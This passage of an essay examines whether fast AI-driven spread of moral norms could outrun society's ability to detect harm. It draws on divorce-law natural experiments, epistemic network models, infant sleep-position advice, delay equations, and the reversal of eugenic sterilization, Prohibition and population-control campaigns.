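By July 2026 Hanson had settled on a general remedy, which was to replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering. *The End Of Culture* also describes two ways to restart the old process: a collapse back to the harsh conditions of past centuries, or the division of the world into insular units. He calls these options terrible or infeasible.

This would take three steps. First, people would learn how to manage culture, perhaps by practising on companies. Second, they would need more competent governments. Hanson's favourite candidate is futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose the goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. Third, people would have to value adaptive success, which he thinks is the hardest step. Failing that, they could adopt a goal that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as having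 a million people live in space. In October Hanson published a follow-up post, "Directed Culture Trials".

A traditionalist could agree with most of Hanson's account of the problem and still reject steering as the solution. Steering requires someone to judge which inherited norms a society can do without, and Burke and Oakeshott doubted that any planner could know this. Church Life Journal's *The Medieval Sources of the West's Peculiar Psychology and Particular Prosperity* quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich as saying there is no evidence that people designed inherited institutions "or even understand what they do". Betting markets are a partial answer, because they can draw on what many people know without requiring anyone to explain it. But people who bet on how a marriage norm will turn out in a century will die before the bet is settled.

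*Considerations on Cultural Drift* says that most national attempts to engineer culture have failed, often with terrifying results. Hanson notes that even China, with all its power over its citizens, has done nothing on a scale likely to fix its birth rate. A government that steered everyone at once would also expose everyone to the same mistake. A follower of Burke would find small, reversible trials in a few willing communities much easier to accept.

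If Hanson is even half right, the argument overstates how well societies tested norms before AI. It compares AI with slow trial and error in many places, but activists, broadcasters and national school systems were already changing norms across whole countries within a generation or two. AI would then be making an old problem worse, and slowing it down would not bring the old process back. How weak the process had already become depends on the standard. Selection by survival has probably weakened since 1700, but some harms are easier to notice now than they were for a villager then, who had no mortality statistics and few ways to hear from people who lived differently.

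Even if this process had already weakened before AI, the remaining variety is no less valuable. In the invented example, the chance that everyone goes wrong rises by about 35 percentage points when the number of cultures drops from a hundred to ten, and by another 55 when it drops from ten to one. Losing those nine cultures therefore does more damage than losing the ninety before them.

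## What do differences between communities reveal?

The United States had about three divorces a year for every thousand people in the late 1960s and more than five by 1980. Over the same years, most states began to allow unilateral divorce, loosely called no-fault divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. The national figures alone can't show whether the new laws caused the rise. But states adopted the laws at different dates and some kept their old ones, so *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence* (Abadie, Angrist and colleagues, 2025) could compare the two groups. Divorce had risen in both. The paper estimates that the laws lowered the divorce rate by 0.22 per thousand people, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

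These divorce laws expressed the moral norm that people should be free to leave a marriage without proving that their spouse did something wrong. A law is not the same as a norm, but these laws took effect on known dates, so their effects are much easier to trace than those of a change in attitudes.

### Why a single date hides the effect

Abadie and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change in the states that adopted a law and subtract the change over the same period in the states that did not. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

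*divorce rate = state effect + year effect + τ × law*

plus some random variation. The state effect covers lasting differences between states, and the year effect covers whatever happened across the whole country in a given year. *Law* is 1 where the new law is in force and 0 elsewhere, and τ is the law's effect.

Suppose every state had adopted the law on 1 January 1970, and the divorce rate then rose by two per thousand. The figures would fit equally well if the law raised the rate by two (τ = 2) and nothing else changed, if the law had no effect (τ = 0) and something else raised the rate by two everywhere, or if the law cut the rate by one (τ = −1) and something else raised it by three. Another fifty years of figures wouldn't help, because the law would be in force in every state throughout. Many other changes in the 1970s could have raised the rate, including legal abortion and the movement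 of married women into paid work.

States that never adopt a law are especially valuable for measuring its effect because they show the nationwide trend without that effect. When Abadie and colleagues left these states out and relied only on differences in timing among the states that reformed, the estimated path of the law's effect tilted up or down depending on which earlier years they used as a baseline. This happens because an effect that grows by the same amount every year looks just like a nationwide trend combined with fixed differences between early and late adopters. Researchers can manage without never-adopting states if they assume that a law has no effect before it passes, but that assumption fails if people change their behaviour in anticipation. A harm that builds up slowly and steadily is therefore hardest to measure when every state has adopted the law.

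### An early benefit and a later cost

Abadie and colleagues tracked each state by the number of years since it reformed its divorce laws. They found that the new laws raised the divorce rate by around 0.3 per thousand for the first seven years and eventually lowered it by around 0.4. The early rise may have come from unhappy couples whom the old laws had kept together.

Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), studied how unilateral divorce laws affected people in the worst marriages. They treated the reforms in 36 states and the District of Columbia as 37 experiments. They compared these places with the other 14 states, five of which had never allowed unilateral divorce and nine of which had allowed it before the wave of reforms began. They used death certificates from 1964 to 1996 and adjusted for unemployment, welfare payments, access to abortion and other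 factors.

For about six years after a reform, women's suicide rates hardly changed. After seven or eight years they were 7 percent lower than expected from the comparison states, and after nineteen years or more they were 16 percent lower. The average decline over twenty years was about 8 percent. Women aged 25 to 65 accounted for most of the decline and teenage girls for almost none, as one would expect if marriage was the reason. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men.

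Stevenson and Wolfers measured domestic violence using household surveys from 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they dealt with conflict. The share of couples in which the husband had been violent in the past year fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reform states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference of about 4.3 points (the figures are rounded) is roughly a third of the average rate. Stevenson and Wolfers think the option of leaving changed even marriages that lasted, because a wife who could leave was in a better position to demand that the violence stop.

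The survey evidence has two weaknesses. By 1976, 31 states had already changed their laws, so the first survey was a poor baseline for life before reform. The surveys also covered only couples who still lived together, so part of the decline may reflect violent marriages ending, which would also be a benefit. Stevenson and Wolfers also found a fall of about 10 percent in killings of women by their partners, but they warn that this decline may have begun before the laws changed.

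In *Is Making Divorce Easier Bad for Children?*, Gruber (2004) studied a different group affected by the same reforms, using forty years of census data to compare adults who had grown up in states with unilateral divorce with adults who had not. According to the NBER's 2001 summary of the same title, those who grew up under the new laws had less education and lower family incomes. They also tended to marry earlier, and these early marriages were more likely to end in separation. Most of the differences were modest. Benevit, in *How have unilateral divorce laws affected family structure*, cites Gruber's figures of 0.6 percent less schooling and 3.2 percent lower income per head. The effects on suicide were larger, with rates about 10 percent higher for women and 5 percent higher for men.

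Gruber thought these effects were too large to come only from the extra divorces. He suggested that the laws also weakened the bargaining position of the parent more committed to the family. Under the old rules, that parent could refuse a divorce to bargain for things like money for the children's education. If Gruber, Stevenson and Wolfers are all correct, letting either spouse leave protected some wives from violence but made some parents less able to protect their children.

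The harm took longer to appear than the benefit. A Californian child who was five when the state's law took effect in 1970 was only 25 at the 1990 census, the last one Gruber used. Someone assessing the reform in 1985 could have found less violence and fewer suicides, but could not yet have known how most of the children would do as adults. If all the states had reformed at the same time, researchers could still have seen the national trends in suicide, schooling and income, but nobody could have said how much the law contributed to each.

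### How well have these findings held up?

Researchers have scrutinized Stevenson and Wolfers's results unusually closely because they have used the divorce data to test new statistical methods. In *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, Goodman-Bacon (2018) found that a simple version of the analysis gives three fewer suicides per million women a year, while the true average effect is closer to five. The simple version partly compares states that reformed late with states that reformed early. Suicides in the early states were still falling because of their own reforms, which made the late states' improvement look smaller than it was.

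Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham (2022) are less convinced. In *Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime*, they reproduced the original suicide estimates, then allowed for the fact that one state's figures from different years are not independent. This widened the margin of error, and the effects on women's suicide, taken together, were no longer statistically significant. One newer method gave a fall of about 7 percent, again not clearly different from zero. They conclude that the laws brought women no net benefit, but that goes too far, because a fall of 7 percent is about the size of the original estimate, and a wide margin of error doesn't show that the effect is zero. They also reproduced the domestic violence result almost exactly, using the original method.

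*Fused Extended Two-Way Fixed Effects for Difference-in-Differences With Staggered Adoptions* (2023) estimates that women's suicide fell by just under 4 percent. *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) finds the divorce data inconclusive as a test of the standard method, but does not treat this as evidence that the published results are wrong. The divorce laws probably saved some women's lives, but it is hard to say how many.

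The evidence that unilateral divorce laws harmed children in the long run is weaker. Rouse (2006), in *Revisiting Gruber (2004)*, reproduced most of Gruber's main findings, then added the 2000 census and found little evidence of strong harm to people who had grown up under the laws. Hayduk and Kleinjans (2023), in *The Long-Term Effects of Unilateral Divorce Laws*, found harm using a 1995 survey and one of the newer methods. Adults who had lived under the laws as children scored lower on conscientiousness, by 0.23 standard deviations for men and 0.17 for women, and some of the effect appeared even when their parents had stayed married. But the survey recorded where people lived in 1995, which may not be where they grew up.

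Gruber's result on suicide is also hard to reconcile with Stevenson and Wolfers's. By the 1990s, many of the younger women in their data had grown up under the new laws, yet suicide fell in that age group too.

When a country changes its law everywhere at once, researchers may still be able to compare groups within it. Sweden made divorce easier nationwide in 1974, so there was no unreformed region to use as a comparison. Hertegård (2024), in *Divorce law reform, family stability, and children's long-term outcomes*, instead compared children of married parents with children of unmarried parents, and with people who had been old enough to finish school before the reform. He estimates that the easier law made children 5.6 percent less likely to graduate from upper secondary school. The law also imposed a six-month waiting period on couples with a child under 16. Families subject to this rule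 for longer were 18.8 percent less likely to divorce, and their children were 1.8 percent more likely to graduate.

Hertegård's first comparison works only if the reform didn't affect unmarried families. If it changed how Swedes in general thought about family life, it affected both groups, and the comparison misses that change. Johnston, Jones and Pope (2025), in *Divorce, Family Arrangements, and Children's Adult Outcomes*, avoid some of these problems by comparing siblings who lived through the same divorce for different numbers of years. They find that divorce lowers children's adult earnings and raises their risk of prison and early death. This method would work even if every country had the same divorce law. But it measures only how divorce affects children, so it can't detect how the possibility of easy divorce affects marriages that last.

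The American studies have a similar limitation, because they tested the law fairly well but hardly tested the moral norm behind it. Divorce also rose in the states that kept their old laws, so something other than the laws was changing nearly everywhere. Americans may have become more willing to leave a bad marriage and less inclined to condemn people who did. If that change in attitudes reached all the states at about the same time, it is part of the year effect, and comparing states cannot show how it affected people.

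### Can people learn more by sharing less?

Comparison is one use of variety. Another is that it can keep a good idea alive after an unlucky start. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated scientists. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, builds on a model by two economists that works roughly as follows:

1. There are two options. Everyone knows how well the old one works. The new one may be slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which.
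2. Each person starts with some degree of confidence that the new option is better.
3. Anyone who is more than 50 percent confident tries the new option. Everyone else uses the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
4. People see their own results and those of anyone they are connected to. They adjust their confidence using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.
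5. They repeat this until the group settles. If everyone goes back to the old option, learning stops, because nobody is testing the new one.

Suppose the new option succeeds 60 percent of the time if it is better and 40 percent of the time if it is worse, and that it is in fact better. Five people, each 60 percent confident that it is better, try it twice each. Together they get four successes and six failures, and a result at least this bad happens about one time in six. If all five see all ten results, everyone's confidence falls to 40 percent and they permanently abandon the better option.

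Now suppose each person sees only their own two results. One succeeded twice, two succeeded once each, and two failed both times. The two who failed both times give up, but the other three continue and may eventually gather enough evidence to persuade them to try again once it is shared.

Zollman found that a community can be more reliable as a whole when its members know less about one another's results, although good results also spread more slowly. In the model, people can abandon the better option without any lying or bullying, because they all respond sensibly to the same misleading evidence at the same time. An AI system that gave millions of people the same moral advice could do worse, because it could spread a conclusion that no results support.

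*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tests the model under a wider range of conditions. Sharing less helped only in a small part of that range, where the problem was hard because the group was small, each person made few attempts, or the two options were almost equally good. In the invented example, if the five people make 100 attempts between them instead of ten, the chance of results bad enough to discourage all of them falls from one in six to about one in sixty, so sharing everything barely reduces reliability and saves time.

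Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real community usually can't tell which kind of problem it has, so the model is a poor basis for advice about how much people should communicate. They are more confident in the broader finding that groups learn better if their members pursue different options for a while. *The Mix Matters*, a more recent paper that uses the same kind of model, similarly finds that giving weight to other people's opinions harms a group's learning only when its members mostly pursue whatever currently looks best. So a community may not need to isolate itself, as long as some of its members keep trying options the majority has dropped.

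Moral norms look like the hard kind of problem. There are few societies, each change takes decades to play out, and the effects are often small compared with other influences. The divorce reforms were about as good as natural experiments get, with 37 changes and good records, yet researchers still disagree about the results half a century later. Zollman's result is therefore more relevant to morals than to a drug trial with thousands of patients, although it describes simulated people.

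### When communities disagree about what counts

Everyone in Zollman's model agrees on what counts as a success, but people who argue about morals often don't. Two people could accept every number in Stevenson and Wolfers and in Gruber and still disagree about unilateral divorce, because one believes that marriage is a promise for life and the other believes that nobody should need permission to leave a marriage. Even people who care only about harm have to weigh fewer beaten wives against children with less schooling, and they can't learn how to do that by comparing states.

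The model also assumes that an option works equally well however many people choose it, which isn't true of norms. Divorce, for example, is probably easier on a child who has several classmates with divorced parents than on a child who has none. A norm might work better or worse in one town than it would if the whole country adopted it, so a local trial can mislead even when people measure its results perfectly.

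But moral arguments usually include factual predictions, which comparisons can test. Many Americans blamed unilateral divorce laws for the decline of the traditional family. The state comparisons suggest that the laws contributed little to the rise in divorce. A defender of lifelong marriage can accept this without giving up any moral belief.

Disagreement about values can improve the evidence, because people with different concerns look for different effects. Stevenson and Wolfers studied how divorce reforms affected people trapped in violent marriages, while Gruber studied the effects on children. If everyone had cared only about the freedom of husbands and wives, perhaps nobody would have studied the children.

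## How far does a harmful norm spread before the harm is noticed?

Even when comparison groups exist, people may take decades to learn from them. Twentieth-century advice on how babies should sleep is a well-documented case, although it was health advice and not a moral norm. Doctors now know that sleeping on the front is a major cause of cot death, the sudden and unexplained death of a baby. In 1955 Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, but the 1956 edition recommended the front. Spock later explained that a baby on its back was more likely to choke on vomit and might flatten one side of its head. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues reviewed 83 childcare books and pamphlets in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) and found that some recommended the front as late as 1988.

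### Four delays

A harmful norm ends only after it causes harm, someone measures the harm, people believe the measurement, and they give up the norm. Each step adds a delay, and feedback latency covers the first two.

The harm from front sleeping came within months, because most cot deaths happen before a baby is six months old, but measuring it took longer. In 1944 a New York pathologist called Abramson noticed that two-thirds of the babies thought to have suffocated were lying face down, though babies didn't usually sleep that way then. The first study to compare the sleeping positions of dead and living babies began in Britain in 1958. Combining its results with those of a second study, published in 1970, would have shown that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of dying.

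Nobody combined the early studies, and it took almost two more decades for people to accept that sleeping on the front was dangerous for babies. No study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986, though several researchers were collecting data. The first overview of the evidence came out in 1988. Gilbert and colleagues crudely estimate that the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991.

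Many people changed quickly once they believed the evidence. In the English county of Avon, the share of healthy babies in a comparison group who slept on their fronts was 58 percent in 1987–89 and 28 percent in 1989–90, after local publicity about the danger. These samples were small, but cot deaths then fell by 50 to 70 percent in many countries after national campaigns. However, a fifth of American mothers still do not put their young babies to sleep on their backs, according to *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

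The length of each delay depends on the norm. A norm that made people drive more dangerously would show up in accident figures within months. Norms that affect children can take much longer to do visible harm. The harm from easier divorce laws, for example, appeared in the schooling and incomes of people who grew up under them. Norms about family size may take longer still. Birth registers record a fall in births within a year, but the fall leads to fewer workers only after about twenty years, and to fewer carers for elderly parents after forty or fifty. Harm also takes longer to measure when the people harmed cannot complain or when nobody counts them.

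People are likely to be slowest to believe evidence when accepting it means admitting guilt. In 1945 the paediatrician Woolley rejected Abramson's warning after experiments in which he covered babies' faces with blankets. He also complained that the suffocation theory made parents blame themselves. Guilt is probably a bigger obstacle to correcting moral norms, because people would have to accept that they had wronged someone, not just that they had followed bad advice.

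Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, breaks down governments' delay in responding to robots in a similar way, but adds the time until help reaches the people affected. Liu does not count public statements as a response, only actions such as changing an enforceable rule or paying for support. By that test, a society that has started to talk about a harmful norm may still be years from correcting it.

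### An illustration of speed and delay

A simple model shows how these delays interact with the speed at which a norm spreads. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real norm. Let the odds of adoption be the number of people who hold the norm divided by the number who do not. Suppose these odds grow at a rate *r* per year, and that people notice the harm *L* years after adoption reaches 5 percent. Here *L* includes the time until harm, measurement and belief. Then

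*odds of adoption when people notice = (0.05 / 0.95) × e^(rL)*

and the share of people who hold the norm is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

| Growth rate *r* | Years until people notice, *L* | *rL* | Share who hold the norm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 89% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 28% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% |

A norm takes about 59 years to spread from 5 to 95 percent of people at the slower rate, and about six years at the faster one. Front sleeping among babies spread at close to the slower rate. Around 1960, 11 percent of healthy babies in a London comparison group slept on their fronts. If that group is comparable with the one in Avon in the late 1980s, the odds of a baby sleeping on its front grew by about 9 percent a year. Whether AI could spread a moral norm ten times as fast depends partly on how much it changes its users'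 views.

The share of people who hold the norm when the harm is noticed depends only on *rL*, the adoption rate times the detection delay. If adoption becomes ten times faster, detection must also become ten times faster to keep that share the same. Smaller improvements may achieve little. With *r* at 1, cutting the delay from ten years to five still leaves the share at 89 percent.

Besides the share, exposure can be measured by the average time people have spent under the norm. In the slow case, the average person (including those who never adopted the norm) spends about 0.8 years under it between the 5 percent mark and the moment people notice the harm. In the fast case, the average reaches 0.8 years after about 3.3 years. So if the harm builds up with time spent under the norm, detection needs to be only about three times faster to keep average exposure the same. If the harm happens once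 and is permanent, as with foot-binding, the share is the better measure and detection must be ten times faster.

The model makes at least four simplifications. One is that everyone eventually adopts the norm. If 30 percent of people never adopted it, adoption could not pass 70 percent, and they would remain as a comparison group.

It also treats *L* as fixed, but rapid adoption could make a harm harder to notice. Gilbert and colleagues found that front sleeping looked less dangerous when it was more common. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds of death were about three times those for back sleeping, and in later studies they were almost seven times. The most likely explanation is that families whose babies were already at low risk were more likely to follow the current advice. When experts recommended front sleeping, the babies still sleeping on their backs would have been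 disproportionately those at higher risk for other reasons, which made back sleeping look more dangerous than it was. If front sleeping had raised the risk by less, the early studies might not have shown any danger.

The model stops when people notice the harm, so it omits the time they need to reverse the norm. If people give up either norm at the slow rate of 0.1 a year, the one that spread slowly falls back to 5 percent in ten years, but the one that spread quickly takes a hundred years. This is the worry in premise 4, that detection and reversal will not speed up as much as adoption. But the Avon figures show that people sometimes abandon a practice much faster than they took it up.

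The model includes the harm from mistaken norms but not the benefit of good norms spreading quickly. The advice to put babies on their backs to sleep also spread quickly, and the speed saved lives. Limiting the spread of every norm to 0.1 a year would have slowed that advice too.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know enough about the harm it will do. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. Its design was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution from traffic. By the time everyone could see the pollution,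 too much else depended on cars to change them easily.

Norms can become entrenched in the same way. Once small families are normal, builders put up smaller homes and employers expect both parents to work, so a couple who want six children face costs that their great-grandparents did not. In the model, the dilemma seems most serious when *rL* is large. If *rL* is small, there is a period when people know about the harm but most have not yet adopted the norm. Rapid spread can remove that period.

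Because nobody can predict a new technology's effects well enough, Collingridge advised people to favour decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and someone who cannot foresee a problem cannot know how much to spend on preparing for it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have worked out a sensible budget for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy recommends pursuing several alternatives and making sure that at least some are easy to correct. This advice resembles the argument for variation between communities, and it requires less foresight than Collingridge's rule.

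Collingridge also thought that dominant experts could hide mistakes. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings were used to set an incorrect limit on safe exposure. If most people consulted the same AI model on moral questions and it kept repeating an early mistake, they could likewise take longer to believe that it was a mistake.

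Another response to the dilemma is to watch moral views while they are changing. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of Google Glass, glasses with a built-in camera, to see how people were giving new meanings to privacy. Researchers can detect a change in moral views early this way, but they cannot tell whether the new view will do harm, because that may depend on how people live once it is common.

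### Do norms form gradually?

In *Shaping new norms for AI*, Baronchelli (2024) argues that AI develops much faster than societies form norms. He means norms for using AI, including laws and conventions, such as whether an author must disclose that a chatbot edited a paper. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure either speed, but his account of how norms form suggests that a steady rate *r* may be misleading.

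According to Baronchelli, models, experiments and data on language suggest that norms which arise without a central authority form in two phases. First, several alternatives compete, possibly for a long time, and none gets far ahead. Then one gains an edge by chance and quickly becomes the only norm, with little or no warning. It need not be the best alternative, because differences in quality may hardly matter unless they are very large.

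If this is right, *r* may be near zero for years and then very high. The sudden phase would be dangerous, but during the long period of competition before it, people would be living under different norms and someone could compare the results. Baronchelli notes that universities' different rules on ChatGPT could in principle have allowed such a comparison, but he expects copying to undermine it, since many universities follow whoever acted first or has the most prestige.

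Baronchelli adds that a committed minority can sometimes switch a whole group to a different norm, even after the group has settled on one. Experiments suggest that about 25 percent of people may be enough, and some models give a lower figure. These experiments tested simple conventions, so they provide little evidence about norms that people would feel guilty for breaking.

### Why late evidence can cause overcorrection

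Fear of responding too late can lead people to act prematurely. Baronchelli's example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and two in towns, and required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead. The law lasted 31 years. Waiting for evidence doesn't fully solve this problem, because late evidence can also lead people to overcorrect.

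The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson proposed an equation in 1948 that shows how:

*dN/dt = a·N(t)·(1 − N(t − τ)/K)*

In a model where an animal population's growth depends on how crowded it was *τ* years ago, the population keeps growing after it passes *K*, the number its surroundings can support, because the delayed figure is still below *K*. It later keeps shrinking after it has fallen below *K*. According to *Global dynamics of a novel delayed logistic equation arising from cell biology* (2019), these swings continue indefinitely when the growth rate *a* times *τ* exceeds π/2, or about 1.57.

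A norm could overshoot if evidence about its effects arrives late. Suppose a society decides that parents supervise their children too loosely, and its evidence is always ten years old. When parents reach the right level of supervision, the evidence still dates from when they were too loose, so people keep pressing them to supervise more. By the time the evidence shows that children have too little freedom, most parents are well past the right level. The correction then goes too far for the same reason.

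Reacting faster makes this worse unless the evidence also arrives sooner. In Hutchinson's equation, a ten-year delay produces permanent swings if *a* is above about 0.16 a year. If *a* is 1 a year, the delay must be under about nineteen months to avoid them. Biologists have criticized the equation because it isn't based on clearly defined births and deaths, and there is no reason to expect norms to share its threshold. AI could still contribute to swings like these if it helped people change their norms faster without helping them see the results sooner.

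Delay can also divide a group. *Consensus-Breaking Global Hopf Bifurcation in Memory-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Crane, 2026) shows mathematically that when its members respond to the past, a stable consensus can give way to repeated swings and opposing factions. In one model of eight linked asset markets, four are overvalued while the other four are undervalued, and then they switch.

Even a good correction can have side effects that appear later. Finland revised its guidelines in favour of back sleeping in 2000, and clinics were slow to follow. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that flattened heads became more common as back sleeping did. Spock had warned of this in 1958. A flattened head is much less serious than a death, but parents can see it, and nobody can identify the particular babies who would have died. Someone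 who looked only at the visible harm might have advised parents to return to front sleeping.

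## How were past rapid moral consensuses reversed?

Many parents who put their babies to sleep face down on medical advice stopped soon after they heard it was dangerous. A norm is harder to drop when people regard it as a duty and governments enforce it. Three well-documented examples from the twentieth century are eugenic sterilization in the United States, national Prohibition, and the population-control campaigns that began in the 1960s. Each had wide support among educated people. Governments later abandoned most of these policies, but doing so took from about a year to more than seventy years.

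### Eugenic sterilization

Eugenicists believed society had a duty to stop "unfit" people from having children. The label could cover people who were mentally ill, disabled, poor or convicted of crimes. Indiana passed the world's first sterilization law in 1907. *A Human Being, and Not a Mere Social Factor* (Leon, 2004) reports that twelve more states followed within a decade, but that officials seldom used the laws and courts struck down seven of them between 1913 and 1918.

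The Supreme Court removed the legal doubt about sterilization laws in 1927. In *Buck v. Bell*, eight of the nine justices allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". American institutions sterilized 322 people in 1925 and 2,362 in 1928 and 1929 combined, according to *Imbeciles*, Cohen's history of the case. Thirty-two states had passed sterilization laws by 1937.

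Catholics were the most effective dissenters. Slightly more than half of American Catholics lived in six states, and only two of these, New York and New Jersey, ever passed a sterilization law. Courts struck down both laws, and neither state managed to replace its law. Even in Colorado, where Catholics made up only about 12 percent of the population, they helped defeat four sterilization bills in a row. Leon explains that they used arguments other Americans could accept, such as that the science was weak, that people were denied a fair hearing, and that the laws unfairly singled out the poor.

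Catholic opposition was less solid at first than this record suggests. In 1911 some Catholic theologians thought the state was entitled to sterilize criminals. According to Leon's *Hopelessly Entangled in Nordic Pre-Suppositions*, two prominent priests worked inside the American Eugenics Society during the 1920s, trying to rid it of racism and class prejudice. They left only after the Pope condemned eugenics in 1930.

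People facing sterilization and their families had objected from early on. *Eugenics, sterilization, and historical memory in the United States* (Stern, 2016) draws on 19,000 Californian sterilization recommendations. Hundreds of families, most often of Mexican origin, refused consent, but the law let officials overrule them. In 1939 Sara Rosas Garcia, a widow with nine children, asked a court to stop an institution from sterilizing her eldest daughter. She lost two to one, and the institution sterilized her daughter in 1941. In Virginia, doctors often did not tell patients what the operation was, and some of these patients spent years trying to have children.

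Scientists were slower to object. Raymond Pearl, a biologist and former active eugenicist, attacked the movement's science in 1927. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association concluded that most of the laws rested more on a wish to improve humanity than on proven facts, and that any sterilization should be voluntary. Time reported the findings, which still allowed for the operation in selected cases. *Eugenical Sterilization*, a review of the committee's book, noted that Paul Popenoe, a leading advocate of sterilization, had conceded that California's institutional insane would generally have too few children to replace themselves even without the operation.

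The criticism helped end eugenics' standing as a respectable science. The movement's main research office closed at the end of 1939, and no state passed its first sterilization law after 1937. But the existing laws stayed in force, and institutions sterilized 1,183 people under them in 1944 and 1,526 in 1950. By 1950, Americans knew that the Nazis had run a much larger programme partly modelled on the American one.

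Utah kept sterilizing people after geneticists stopped supporting the claim that it would prevent disability or crime. In 1961, lawmakers changed the test for sterilization to whether a person was likely to be a fit parent. Tabery, Novak and colleagues (2023), in *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*, confirmed 830 sterilizations in the state between 1925 and 1974. Among patients whose age they knew, the most common age group was 15 to 19.

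Cohen credits the end of forced sterilization to a change in attitudes towards disabled and other marginalized people in the 1960s. At least fifteen states repealed their sterilization laws between 1965 and 1979. California's lawmakers voted unanimously for repeal in 1979, and Stern writes that they were astonished to find the law still on the books. Oregon ordered its last forced sterilization in 1981 and abolished its eugenics board, by then renamed, in 1983. The states had sterilized between 60,000 and 70,000 people, about 20,000 of them in California.

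Governors began to apologise for sterilizations in 2002. North Carolina approved compensation in 2013, Virginia in 2015 and California in 2021. California eventually paid $35,000 to each survivor it approved. Its victim compensation board (CalVCB) had approved 122 claims by December 2024. CalVCB's *2024 FISCP Annual Report to the Legislature* (2024) shows that 119 of the claimants had been in state prisons, where the programme covered sterilizations after 1979, and only three had been in the old institutions. The board had found current addresses for 123 other likely survivors from the era of those institutions and written to them, but none applied before the deadline.

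### Prohibition

National Prohibition ended much sooner. Temperance campaigners had argued for most of a century that drink ruined families, and many states and counties had already gone dry. *Alcohol Prohibition*, a history of the movement, notes that the First World War then created favourable conditions for a national ban. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and the states ratified it in thirteen months. The ban on making and selling alcohol took effect in January 1920.

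Brewers opposed Prohibition, as did many city-dwellers and immigrants. Connecticut and Rhode Island never ratified the amendment, and New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. Smugglers were soon fighting over territory, and people drank whatever they could find. Over Christmas 1926, about thirty New Yorkers died from drinking industrial alcohol, which manufacturers had poisoned on government orders to make it undrinkable. The Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Prohibition in the United States* (2023) cites an estimate that drinking fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose again to 60 to 70 percent.

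Many Americans had lost faith in Prohibition by the late 1920s, but according to *Repeal*, a history of how it ended, it took the Great Depression to make politicians act. Governments needed money and could tax legal alcohol. Opponents were also better organized by then. Pauline Sabin, a prominent Republican who had once supported Prohibition, founded a women's organization against it in 1929, which made it harder for the ban's defenders to claim to speak for wives and mothers. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and by December enough states had ratified it to end Prohibition.

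Sources disagree about whether Prohibition was a mistake. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it a failure on all counts, while Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues that on few subjects does popular opinion differ so much from what scholars know. The economist David Jacks and his co-authors compared cities that allowed alcohol again sooner with those that did so later, much as researchers did with divorce laws. They estimate that repeal cut homicides by 14.7 percent and deaths from other accidents, including poisonings, by 10.1 percent, which could mean as many as 3,400 fewer deaths a year in cities. But earlier work had found that repeal greatly increased infant deaths, and they conclude that repeal was most likely bad for public health overall.

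A society can reverse a norm without first learning what effects the norm had. Prohibition was clearly a mistake if judged by whether the people who lived under it rejected it, but it may not have been one if judged by deaths. Counting only deaths, however, leaves out the loss of a pleasure and a freedom that people valued.

### Population control

In the 1960s many demographers, foundations and governments came to believe that population growth would cause famine and keep poor countries poor. Paul Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The United Nations set up a population fund in 1969, and donors encouraged poor countries to set targets for contraception. For many officials, slowing births became a moral duty that could outweigh a couple's own wishes.

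The Catholic Church objected to artificial contraception itself. At a 1974 United Nations conference in Bucharest, many delegates from poor countries argued that poverty was more a cause of large families than a result of them. India's delegation was among them, yet within two years India was running one of the harshest population control campaigns in the world.

Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed its opponents and censored the press. In 1976 it began a sterilization drive. Officials had quotas to fill, and some withheld wages, licences or rations until people agreed to the operation. Doctors performed about 8.3 million sterilizations in the year to March 1977, roughly three times the previous year's total. An official inquiry later counted 1,774 deaths linked to the campaign. Protests turned violent in 1976, but censorship kept much of the news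 from spreading. Gandhi then called an election for March 1977 and lost badly in the northern states where the campaign had been most brutal. The following year, sterilizations fell below one million.

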